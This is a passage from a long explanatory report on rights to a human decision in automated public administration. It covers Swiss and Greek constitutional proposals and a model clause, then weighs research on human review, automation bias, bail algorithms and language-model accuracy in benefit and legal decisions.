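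Krähenmann had reason to be confident, because Geneva in June 2023 and Neuchâtel in November 2024 had each added digital integrity to their constitutions with more than 90 per cent in favour. Their texts cover matters such as the right to be forgotten and the right to a life offline. According to Swissinfo, Zurich's text went further on points including the right not to be judged by a machine.

Zurich's voters had to accept or reject each package as a whole, so the votes do not show that this clause caused the initiative's defeat. Someone who wanted human officials but thought the right to be forgotten was unworkable had to accept both rights or reject both. The initiative also contained a right not to be monitored, measured and analysed, which could have obstructed the police. In the debate, the government took its examples from the right to be forgotten and the right to a life offline,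 and hardly discussed machines.

The campaigns differed too. Political parties in Geneva and Neuchâtel were almost unanimously in favour, while two large parties in Zurich opposed even the counter-proposal. The counter-proposal got 19 percentage points more support than the initiative, but it softened several rights and dropped others, so the gap doesn't show how the clause on human decisions affected support. A survey with a separate question on each right would be better evidence.

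Even a yes vote would have done little for Irena, because federal law governs Swiss unemployment insurance and overrides cantonal constitutions. The right would have mattered more for social assistance, which the cantons run.

Judges may still develop the meaning of the articles in Geneva and Neuchâtel. Alexander Barclay, Geneva's delegate for digital policy, expects the meaning of digital integrity to evolve in court and thinks it should stay fairly broad. A Geneva court could therefore rule either way on whether an unexplained automated refusal violates digital integrity, and a claimant has no explicit text to cite. Pascal Mahon, a law professor in Neuchâtel, doubts that the new right is needed, because the federal constitution already protects personal freedom.

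### Greece's clause on AI

The Greek government wants to mention AI in the national constitution. The proposed text, as translated in The Star's *Greece, birthplace of democracy, seeks to put humanity ahead of AI*, begins, "Artificial intelligence shall serve the freedom of the individual and the prosperity of society". The rest calls for reducing AI's risks and using its advantages. Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis presented the revision as a way to take care of the world today's children will live in.

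The governing party's official proposal of 2 June 2026, Νέα Δημοκρατία's *Αιτιολογική Έκθεση*, adds nothing to that sentence and contains no right to reasons, review or a human decision. It does not specify who must ensure that AI serves freedom, and a claimant cannot sue a technology. The clause mentions only artificial intelligence, so it would probably not apply to a fixed-rule program like Robodebt. A government could also use the clause's wording about advantages to defend automating more decisions.

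Konstantinos Komaitis of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warns in the Greek newspaper To Vima that a vague reference to AI would be symbolic. He wants the constitution to ensure that decisions affecting people's rights remain "explainable, reviewable, and attributable to human authorities". He also wants people to have a meaningful way to challenge such decisions, independent bodies to examine the systems, and human judgment to remain decisive where a decision would change someone's life. These demands could help Irena much more than the government's sentence, though courts would still have to determine which decisions are life-changing.

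Greece's constitution already gives people a right to be heard before the administration acts against their rights or interests. A court could apply this right to decisions made by software without a new clause. Requiring explanations and human responsibility, as Komaitis demands, would therefore add more than another general promise of fair procedure would.

The final text may be stronger than the proposal. According to *Βουλή*, a report by the Greek news agency AMNA, the governing party said in the parliamentary committee that people should be able to go to court when misuse of AI violates their constitutional rights. It also wanted an independent authority to receive complaints. The socialist party PASOK proposed a separate article on digital rights, including protection against digital manipulation, but it did not ask for human decisions either. The nationalist party Greek Solution called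 for firm limits that would apply to every technology. It also said that nobody could disagree with the government's sentence, which suggests that the sentence probably would not restrain anyone very much.

The procedure requires two successive parliaments. The first chooses which provisions to revise, and the second revises them. A provision needs at least 180 of the 300 votes in one parliament and 151 in the other, in either order, according to The Press Project, a Greek news site. Skai.gr's *Συνταγματική Αναθεώρηση* (2026) reports that on 16 September 2026 the AI clause got 161 votes in favour and 95 against, while 37 members voted "present". The next parliament will therefore need 180 votes to adopt it. Skai.gr describes "present" as a refusal to take a position for now, so an agreement is possible, but the parties that withheld their votes will influence the wording.

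### Proposals for Europe and the world

In 2021 the German lawyer and novelist Ferdinand von Schirach published *Jeder Mensch* ("Every Person"), a short book that proposes six new fundamental rights for the EU. Article 3 would give everyone a right that the algorithms burdening them be transparent, verifiable and fair. It would also require a human being to make major decisions.

The article's second sentence has no exceptions, which makes it stricter than Article 22 of the GDPR. It doesn't define "major", and the word "fair" would cause even more disputes, since a system can treat people equally by one measure and unequally by another. If the EU added the article to its Charter of Fundamental Rights, the Charter's general rule on limits would apply, so legislators could still make proportionate exceptions. The Charter binds member states only when they apply EU law, so the article might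 not cover decisions about a purely national benefit.

Von Schirach's Article 6 would let anyone sue in the European courts over systematic violations of the Charter. Individuals can rarely challenge EU legislation there directly. The new right could be useful against faulty software, because a single case could deal with an error that affected thousands of people. But every member state would have to agree to add rights to the Charter, and the EU has not taken up the proposal.

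In *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision* (2023), Yuval Shany, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, considers whether such a right belongs in international human rights law. He looks at how lawmakers and campaigners have justified new human rights through moral claims, an analysis of the problem, and broad political support. These criteria are mostly descriptive. They help predict whether a right is ready for legal recognition, but they cannot establish that it should exist.

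The moral claim for a right to a human decision is the familiar one that the state should not treat people as mere objects or data points. The problem analysis is less complete. Robodebt and MiDAS show that automated decisions can do enormous harm, but a campaigner would also have to show that a human decision, rather than better data, clear letters or a quick appeal, would have prevented it. Political support looks mixed. Many countries have some version of the right in their data protection laws, but the states that negotiated the Framework Convention on AI removed human oversight from the first draft's list of safeguards. By Shany's criteria, rights to be given reasons and to contest a decision would probably be easier to establish, since most legal systems recognise them in some form.

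### A model clause

The proposals leave much of the work to courts. A more complete clause might read:

> (1) Before a public authority makes a decision with serious consequences for a person, that person may put their case. The authority must give reasons for its decision and must reconsider it if the person challenges it. (2) If software made the decision or largely determined it, the person may demand a new decision from an official who has the power to change the result. (3) Parliament may restrict these rights by statute if an important public interest requires it and the restriction is proportionate. It may not abolish the duty to give reasons or the right to challenge a decision. (4) A court may annul a decision or set aside a statute that violates this article. It may order the authority to correct other decisions with the same fault.

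The right belongs to any person, including foreigners, because they would otherwise lose protection in visa and asylum cases. Drafters would have to decide whether companies count as persons. A developer that files hundreds of permit applications could demand an official for each one, so reserving paragraph 2 for human beings may be sensible. Public authorities bear the duty, and they should not be able to escape it by hiring a contractor to run the software.

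Paragraph 1 applies to every serious decision, whoever or whatever makes it. Paragraph 2 applies only where software is used, but the software need not be artificial intelligence, so it covers the program that compares 22 with 26. The words "largely determined" follow the SCHUFA judgment and prevent an authority from avoiding the rule by having an official sign the decision. But Irena could hardly prove how much a score influenced that official, so the clause would protect her better if the authority had to prove that the official really made the decision.

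The right to a human decision applies only on request. Software could go on deciding most claims, which would reduce the cost and the risk of locking in a less accurate method. However, people who never ask for a human decision would not get one. Legislation should also let a person who challenges an automated award keep it until an official decides. Austria's new procedure does not allow this.

Paragraph 3 allows exceptions in emergencies. After a flood, parliament could let software pay 500 euros to every household in the area without hearing anyone first, and let people who received nothing object afterwards. Parliament could not abolish objections to save money. If good tests showed that officials made the results worse in one type of case, parliament could remove the right to a human decision there, and a court could examine the tests. Someone who thinks the state owes people a human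 decision even when it is less accurate would want paragraph 3 to protect that right too.

The last paragraph provides the remedy that the Greek proposal lacks. Annulling a decision helps the person who sued, and setting aside a statute prevents parliament from authorising the same method again. Drafters might add compensation, so that a violation costs the authority more than the one dollar in *Carey v. Piphus*. The order to correct similar decisions could matter most, because a single order could have covered every debt that Robodebt calculated by averaging, including those that nobody appealed.

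## Whether human review corrects errors

The model clause would let Irena demand a new decision from an official, who could correct the error by finding the five missing weeks. But an official can also misread a file and replace a correct decision with a wrong one, so review reduces errors only if it corrects more than it creates.

### The arithmetic

Suppose software gets a share *e* of its decisions wrong. Reviewers correct a share *c* of these errors, but they also spoil a share *w* of the decisions that were right. Review helps only when:

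e × c > (1 − e) × w

Reviewers might, for example, correct half of the software's errors (c = 0.5) and wrongly overturn 3 per cent of its correct decisions (w = 0.03). If the software errs in 10 per cent of cases, review helps, because it corrects errors in 5 per cent of all cases and introduces them in 2.7 per cent. If the software improves until it errs in only 2 per cent, the same reviewers do harm, because they correct errors in 1 per cent of all cases and introduce them in about 2.9 per cent. They now have fewer errors to find and more correct decisions to overturn. Review reduces the total number of errors only when the software's error rate is above w ÷ (c + w), which is about 5.7 per cent in this example.

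Review on request can still help at the lower error rate, because people with a wrong decision are more likely to ask for it. If half of them ask, and only 2 per cent of people with a correct decision do, about a third of the contested decisions are wrong, compared with 2 per cent of all decisions. The table shows the results for 10,000 decisions (all figures are invented).

| Software's error rate | Decisions reviewed | Errors corrected | Right decisions spoiled | Errors left |
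|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | All 10,000 | 500 | 270 | 770 |
| 2% | All 10,000 | 100 | 294 | 394 |
| 2% | 296 contested | 50 | 6 | 156 |

As with hearings, vague letters would undo the gain. If 5 per cent of each group asked for review, the reviewers would correct 5 wrong decisions and overturn about 15 correct ones. People who ask may also send in payslips that the software never had, which should raise *c*.

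The formula counts all errors equally, but they may not do equal harm. If only people who were refused ask for review, then when review overturns a correct decision, the state pays someone who was not entitled to the money. A legislature may reasonably accept several such mistakes to correct one wrongful refusal.

### When people follow a wrong suggestion

Automation bias lowers *c*, because reviewers accept errors they could have caught. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to win the radiologists' trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5 per cent when it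 was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 per cent.

These results give rough values for both *c* and *w*. The very experienced radiologists corrected 45.5 per cent of the AI's wrong suggestions but changed 17.7 per cent of its right ones to wrong answers, so their review would reduce errors only if the AI were wrong in more than about 28 per cent of cases. For the inexperienced radiologists, the break-even rate is about 50 per cent. The study began with ten correct suggestions to win the radiologists' trust, which a real system would not do, so the figures may not hold in a hospital and are even less certain to hold in a benefits office.

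Reviewers are also less likely to correct an error when doing so takes more effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work. An official who can accept a refusal with one click but must write a page to reverse it has the same reason to let it stand.

Many of these experiments used people with little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Several of the nine paid online workers to do unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether someone would reoffend. The evidence of bias was much weaker or absent when experts did realistic work.

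People reviewing a language model's output can also reject a wrong answer without finding the right one. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment in which people saw a model's two best answers to a question. They adopted its suggestion 77 per cent of the time when the model was right and 61 per cent of the time when it was wrong. When they rejected a wrong suggestion, they answered correctly only 28.9 per cent of the time.

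A chatbot's tone may also affect how people use its advice. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) tested several versions of a chatbot with community health workers. The workers trusted 90 per cent of its wrong advice when it sounded like a friend, but followed only 9.1 per cent when it sounded like the health department. They still trusted 90.5 per cent of the official-sounding version's correct advice. The study needs to be repeated before an agency relies on such a large effect from tone alone.

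### Judges and caseworkers

American judges often overrule risk scores when they decide on bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw a risk score and a recommendation in randomly chosen cases. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in about 30 per cent of cases when the judge had not seen it, and in about 25 per cent when the judge had. Seeing the recommendations did not make the judge's decisions measurably more accurate. But following them automatically would have produced more errors, partly because they called for cash bail too often, so the judge's overrides seem to have corrected more errors than they introduced.

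*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compared judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic region with an algorithm that would have released the same share of defendants. The judges' overrides raised the share of released defendants who missed court or were rearrested by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than if they had chosen at random.

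The remaining 10 per cent did better than the algorithm. They seem to have made good use of facts the algorithm did not have, and in a survey they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after a different defendant was arrested for a violent crime while on release. Fewer of the better judges had worked in law enforcement, but the two groups otherwise had similar backgrounds and experience. A court therefore could not easily pick out the better judges in advance.

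The two studies are compatible, since they concern different tools and courts, and judges have more to correct when a tool is worse. Neither study shows judges blindly following the software. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, likewise finds frequent overrides, little sign of over-reliance and at most modest effects on decisions.

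Judges may also follow a recommendation because it protects them from blame. Albright's study of bail decisions in Kentucky found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, explains that the recommendations changed decisions even when the risk predictions stayed the same. Albright suggests that a judge who follows the recommendation has less to fear if the defendant reoffends. A benefits official has a similar incentive to refuse a flagged claim if they could be blamed for paying a fraudster but not for following the flag.

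The most encouraging evidence comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault made the system show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with the scores they should have seen.

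The staff investigated 66 per cent of the cases that the system marked for mandatory investigation, and 57 per cent of those it had marked by mistake. They needed a supervisor's approval to drop any of these cases. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose risk the system had underestimated, and about 30 per cent of the others. These figures are not enough to calculate *c* and *w*, because whether an investigation is justified depends on more than whether the score is correct.

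The staff could hear the call and look up the family's records themselves, so they did not depend on the faulty data. They had also learned the job before the score existed. New employees who have always worked with a score may be less able to notice when it is wrong.

### When people and AI work together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, measuring differences in standard deviations so that tasks with different scoring could be compared. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better.

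The averages combine cases where human involvement helped with cases where it did harm. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both, with an effect size of 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse, with an effect size of 0.54. In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On the birds, they were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. People who knew the subject were better at judging when to overrule the AI.

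Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern in newer research on generative AI, including language models. Across 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the much smaller group of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this may reflect other differences between the experiments.

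Medical studies suggest something similar. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnoses, although the model did well alone. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), language models helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and biased answers removed much of the gain. Current models are far better than GPT-4, but this does not make review more useful, because reviewers have fewer errors to correct.

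Most of these experiments gave the person and the AI the same information. Irena's reviewer may have her payslips and her letter about the hospital, which the software didn't have, so the average results probably understate how much review can help when someone contests a refusal.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Governments often require human oversight without checking whether it works. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised the official's discretion, and 7 required "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people cannot reliably provide the protection these policies promise.

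Green's second objection is that the policies make faulty systems look acceptable. In *Loomis*, for example, the court accepted the COMPAS score because the judge could overrule it and would have imposed the same sentence anyway. Green points out that a score is useless if it cannot change any decision, and that the court should have examined its quality if it can.

Human oversight can also shift blame from a system to the people using it. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work. But he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, and the detectives had not chosen it. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) add in *Strange Loops* that a process that only appears to involve a person can mislead the people it affects. For example, people might not challenge a refusal if they believe the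 official who signed it weighed their case.

Green would require agencies to justify a system in writing before they use it, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to obtain public review and approval. If a system needs frequent overrides, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

Green seems to overstate what people cannot do, given the hotline staff in Allegheny County and the better judges. Better software would not always solve the problem, because even an excellent program cannot account for a hospital stay that nobody recorded. But Green is right that an agency that relies on reviewers to make its software safe should have to show that they correct more errors than they create.

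### What makes review meaningful

Reviewers need the authority to change the result, but authority alone does not ensure that they correct errors. The judges who did worse than the algorithm had ample authority to overrule it.

Reviewers also need time. Clyde (2021) argues in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* that an agency with enough staff to review every decision properly would not need the software. This is a serious objection to reviewing every decision, but a much weaker one to reviewing only contested decisions. In the example above, officials would have to examine 296 files instead of 10,000.

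Independent evidence probably matters most. The Allegheny staff could check the original records, whereas a reviewer who sees only the score has little basis for disagreeing with it. An experiment on fact-checking in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) suggests that withholding the AI's verdict can help. When people saw only the evidence the AI had found, their accuracy rose from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent when its verdict was right, and did not fall when it was wrong. In Irena's case, the software could show the official the register and the payslips side by side without recommending a refusal.

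Green also considers it promising to have reviewers make a preliminary decision before they see the software's output. An official would read Irena's file, write down a decision, and only then learn what the software had decided. If the two decisions differed, a second official could look at the case. Milder measures may not be enough. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several prompts meant to make people examine a language model's work more critically, and found few significant differences in how often they missed its errors.

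*Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out that an agency also has to choose which decisions reviewers see. If it sends them only the cases in which the software reports low confidence, they will never see the software's confident mistakes. Reviewing a random sample of the other cases would reveal some of these. The agency could also give reviewers cases whose correct outcome it already knows, to measure *c* and *w* directly.

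### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, a public body that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

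These duties cover several of the conditions for meaningful review, but they do not guarantee that anyone will review Irena's case. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes between people who approve each decision, people who step in only for exceptions, and people who monitor overall performance. Article 14 generally does not specify which of these roles the reviewers must have. But when a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law may waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate.

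Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch and no limit on the correct decisions they may wrongly overturn. Its rule on automation bias may achieve little by itself, since Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check the system. The AI Omnibus has postponed Article 14 until December 2027 for software that assesses benefit claims.

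## How machine and human decisions compare in accuracy

Human review reduces errors only if the software is wrong often enough, and the case for using software depends partly on how often officials are wrong. Agencies rarely know either error rate. For some decisions, nobody can measure these rates because people disagree about what the right decision would be.

### What counts as a right decision

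Irena's payslips can settle whether she worked 27 weeks, so anyone testing the software has to use them too. If the testers compare its refusal only with the register, which shows 22 weeks, they will count a wrong decision as correct.

A judge who decides on bail has to predict whether the defendant will return to court. If a tool estimates a 30 per cent risk that a defendant will disappear and the defendant does, the tool was not necessarily wrong, so such predictions can only be tested over many cases. The share of correct predictions can be misleading. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that if fewer than 5 per cent of people reoffend, a tool that predicts nobody will reoffend is right more than 95 per cent of the time.

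Researchers often measure a tool's accuracy by its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who reoffends than to a randomly chosen person who does not. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect tool gives 1. One review found values between 0.64 and 0.73 for American pretrial tools. AUC does not determine how high a risk justifies jail, which depends on how one weighs the harm of jailing people who would not reoffend against the harm of releasing people who would.

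Hardship, good faith and "reasonable efforts" are matters of judgment, so no document or later event will show whether Irena did enough in March. Researchers usually check instead whether a machine agrees with experts or treats similar cases alike. Agreement with officials cannot show that a machine is better than they are, because by that measure the officials are always right. And a machine can treat similar cases alike while getting all of them wrong.

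### Facts and calculations

Language models have become much better at calculating taxes and benefits. In July 2025, *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) reported that the best models got less than a third of simplified US tax returns right. PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* (2026) tests models on 18 kinds of tax and benefit amounts for 100 households. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, got 88.2 per cent exactly right, and GPT-6 Sol, released in September, got 95.0 per cent.

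The two tests are not directly comparable, because a single wrong amount can make a whole tax return wrong. If a model had to calculate 18 amounts for each household and got each one right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, only 40 per cent of households would have no errors. In practice, errors probably cluster in households with complicated taxes, so the share without errors would be higher.

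PolicyEngine takes its correct answers from its own fixed-rule program. An agency doesn't need a language model for this kind of work, because ordinary software applies fixed rules to complete and correct data more reliably than any person. Machine superiority is beyond serious dispute only for this kind of decision. Even here, it depends on programmers translating the rules correctly, and Colorado's programmers mistranslated them more than 900 times.

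Agencies' own figures rarely allow a direct comparison of human and machine accuracy. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that overpayments and underpayments came to 10.93 per cent of all food benefits in the 2024 financial year. This figure measures money rather than decisions, and the staff who made the payments also used software, so it is not a human error rate. Some of the errors came from wrong information that households had reported, which a program would also have used.

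Establishing the facts is much harder for a machine than calculating with them. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to Irena's case. The researchers wrote 250 questions about unemployment insurance with help from Colorado's labour department. They withheld one to four necessary facts from 56 per cent of the questions, so that the correct answer to those was to ask for more information.

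Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 and Google's NotebookLM decided 84 to 90 per cent of benefit claims correctly when given all the facts. When facts were missing, they recognised the gap in only 15 per cent of cases on average and decided the rest anyway. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused the benefit in 68 per cent of the incomplete cases, although nothing in them disqualified the claimant.

Telling the models to withhold a decision when facts were missing helped, but it made some of them too cautious. GPT 5.2's accuracy rose from 30 to 90 per cent on incomplete cases but fell from 85 to 68 per cent on complete ones. A three-step checklist worked better. The system lists what the law requires, looks for a fact to match each requirement, and checks the result before it may decide. With this method, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 89 per cent of the time on both complete and incomplete cases.

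Newer models have replaced all of those in the study and may recognise gaps better. The checklist is also limited because it treats a stated fact as established unless something else in the file contradicts it. It should reveal the conflict between the register and Irena's payslips if both are in the file, but if the file contained only the register, 22 weeks would look like a complete answer.

The Colorado study did not test human officials on the same questions, so it cannot show whether they would have done better. *InsClaimBench* (2026) tested six models on private insurance claims. The models correctly decided whether the insurer should pay in 74 to 80 per cent of cases, but their scores fell to between 48 and 73 per cent when they also had to get the amount right. A benefits office applies different rules, but it too has to work out what happened from incomplete documents. On this evidence,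 it is plausible that future models will establish facts better than human officials, but this has not yet been shown.

### Selective labels

To find out whether an algorithm predicts flight better than a judge, researchers need to know which defendants would flee if released. They can observe this only for defendants whom a judge released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decision selects the cases in which the outcome, or "label", becomes known.

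Court records don't show how many jailed defendants would have missed court if released, which makes it hard to compare a judge's decisions with an algorithm's. Suppose 1,000 defendants look identical on paper. A judge releases 800, of whom 80 (10 per cent) miss their court date, and jails the other 200. If the judge jailed them because of a dislike of their tattoos, about 10 per cent of them would have missed court too. The judge then jailed 200 people to prevent 20 absences, and an algorithm that released them would look far more sensible. But if the judge jailed them because their families said in court that they were planning to leave the country, 120 of them might have fled. The court records would be the same in both cases, so a researcher who applies the 10 per cent rate to the jailed defendants may be wrong.

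Court records show whether a defendant fled only if a judge released them, which affects what an algorithm learns from those records. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained on them estimates how likely a defendant is to flee if a judge has already thought it safe to release that kind of person, which is not the estimate its users want. Researchers can fill in the missing outcomes statistically, but according to *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026), every method rests on assumptions that nobody can verify.

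Benefits offices have the same difficulty with fraud. An office that investigates only flagged claims learns nothing about fraud in the others, so the flags may look more accurate than they are. The 26-week condition does not have this problem, because Irena's payslips exist whether or not the office pays her.

Bail comparisons have a further complication, which economists call omitted payoffs. A judge may release a low-paid single parent despite some risk of flight, because jail would harm the children. This would count as a mistake under an algorithm that predicts flight, although the judge may have predicted the risk accurately and given more weight to the children's welfare.

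### Bail algorithms against judges

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with both problems in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of bail in New York City. The law there narrowed what judges could consider, which reduced the problem of omitted payoffs. To deal with selective labels, the researchers relied on the courts' more or less random assignment of cases to judges, some of whom were much more lenient than others.

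Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers know which of the lenient judge's 90 missed court, so they can let the algorithm choose 10 of them to jail and count how many of the remaining 80 missed court. Because the two judges see similar cases, the researchers can compare that count with the one for the 80 defendants the strict judge released.

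The algorithm, which combined many decision trees, did considerably better than the judges. In simulations, its use could have reduced crime, measured mainly by missed court dates, by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or reduced the number of people jailed by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. These upper figures depend partly on assumptions about defendants whom even the most lenient judges had jailed.

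The study also suggests that the judges gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of something minor and jail low-risk people accused of something serious. Strict judges jailed extra defendants from all levels of risk, rather than just the next riskiest. A second model, trained only to imitate the judges, did better than they did because it reproduced their general approach without their inconsistency from one case to the next.

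Ashesh Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what the judges wanted to achieve. He estimated, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, that at least 20 per cent of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Letting an algorithm decide the cases in which such mistakes occurred improved the results, but whether letting it decide all cases did so depended on how bad one considers unnecessary jailing compared with crime.

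A better-known study seemed to show that people were as accurate as machines. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid recruited people online, gave them short descriptions of defendants from Broward County, Florida, and asked whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. Individuals were right about 63 per cent of the time, and COMPAS, the program in the *Loomis* case, was right about 65 per cent of the time. A formula that used only age and previous convictions did about as well as COMPAS.

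The participants probably predicted more accurately than judges would. They learned after each answer whether they had been right, which judges seldom do, and later studies without this feedback found much lower human accuracy. They also saw only a few relevant facts, whereas a judge has to pick these out from police reports, pleas and the defendant's manner. The success of the simple formula suggests that neither people nor machines can predict reoffending very well from such data.

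Under stated assumptions, one purpose-built algorithm predicted flight better than judges in New York. Similar results are plausible elsewhere, but as the Dane County trial illustrates, an agency cannot assume them for the tool it has bought.

### How far apart human adjudicators are

The result of a case can depend heavily on which official decides it, although comparisons with machines often treat human officials as a fixed standard. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales and colleagues found that Colombians who applied for asylum in the Miami immigration court had a 5 per cent chance of success with one judge and 88 per cent with another. The US Government Accountability Office estimated in 2017 that a typical disability claim's chance of success could vary by as much as 46 percentage points between judges.

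These gaps give a rough minimum for how often the human judges were wrong, even though nobody knows the right answers. If the two Miami judges had similar cases, and each case had one right answer, their error rates would add up to at least 83 per cent, whatever share of applicants deserved asylum. Their average error rate would therefore be at least 41.5 per cent. By the same reasoning, the disability judges at the two extremes would have been wrong in at least 23 per cent of cases on average. Most judges' approval rates are much closer together, so these figures do not apply to judges in general.

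Software would remove differences between judges by applying one standard to everyone, but that standard could still be wrong. For example, a program that refused every asylum application would be perfectly consistent. A difference between two judges also does not prove that either of them was wrong if reasonable people can disagree about what a case deserves.

### Language models as judges

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) is the best-known comparison of a language model with real judges. It tested GPT-4o on the war crimes appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had given to federal judges. Unlike the judges, GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy for the defendant, much like law students who had taken the same test. Several prompts meant to make it decide more like a judge failed.

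Posner and Saran then repeated an experiment in which judges decided which state's law applied to a case. The judges were inconsistent and sometimes made factual or legal errors, while the newer GPT-5 made none, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a University of Chicago Law School report on a lecture Posner gave in April 2026. OpenAI has released stronger models since, so the result probably understates what current models can do.

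The second experiment is good evidence that a model can apply a clear legal rule to clear facts more reliably than a busy judge, but weaker evidence about judgment. Posner and Saran count any departure from the law as an error, but acknowledge that under a flexible legal standard, a judge who departs from the usual result may be using discretion the law allows. Posner thinks rigid consistency may be a weakness and asked his audience whether they would want law students as judges.

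Studies of flexible standards mostly find that models and people decide differently, without showing which are better. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models' and people's judgments of what is reasonable in various situations. People's answers varied widely, while the models' answers were similar. If people honestly disagree about whether two job applications in a month are a reasonable effort for someone whose father is sick, a model that always gives the same answer is more predictable, but nobody can say it is more accurate.

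In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026), a study of disability certificates, physicians and psychologists granted a benefit slightly more often than language models did. Both the professionals and the models often made decisions about who needed long-term help that did not fit their own ratings of how well the person could function. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that irrelevant good impressions influenced language models less than they influence people, but that the models tended even more than people to judge someone more favorably for having been a victim.

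A persuasive decision can also be wrong. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had models predict judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and explain their predictions. Predictions with more comprehensive reasoning were hardly more likely to be right (a correlation of 0.08). Three models that graded the answers agreed with one another much more than three human graders did, but they did not agree well with the humans.

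An answer can be clearly wrong even when a question has no single right answer. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the entrance exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. GPT-4.1 found more than 97 per cent of formal details such as dates and parties, but the models averaged below 40 per cent on legal analysis. Human judges found that a draft ruling looked legitimate at first, but not when they read it carefully. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4.1, but in October 2026 the best of them, Claude Fable 5.1, scored only 75.44 per cent on Vals AI's *Immigration Bench* (2026), a set of 262 expert-written questions about guidance on US immigration law.

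One experiment found that machines applied clear legal rules to agreed facts more accurately than humans did, and this is plausibly true of such tasks in general. For standards such as hardship, good faith and reasonable efforts, accuracy can't be compared until someone decides what to measure. An agency could still show that a model makes fewer obvious mistakes than human officials do, such as overlooking a letter about a hospital stay.

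### When one system repeats its errors

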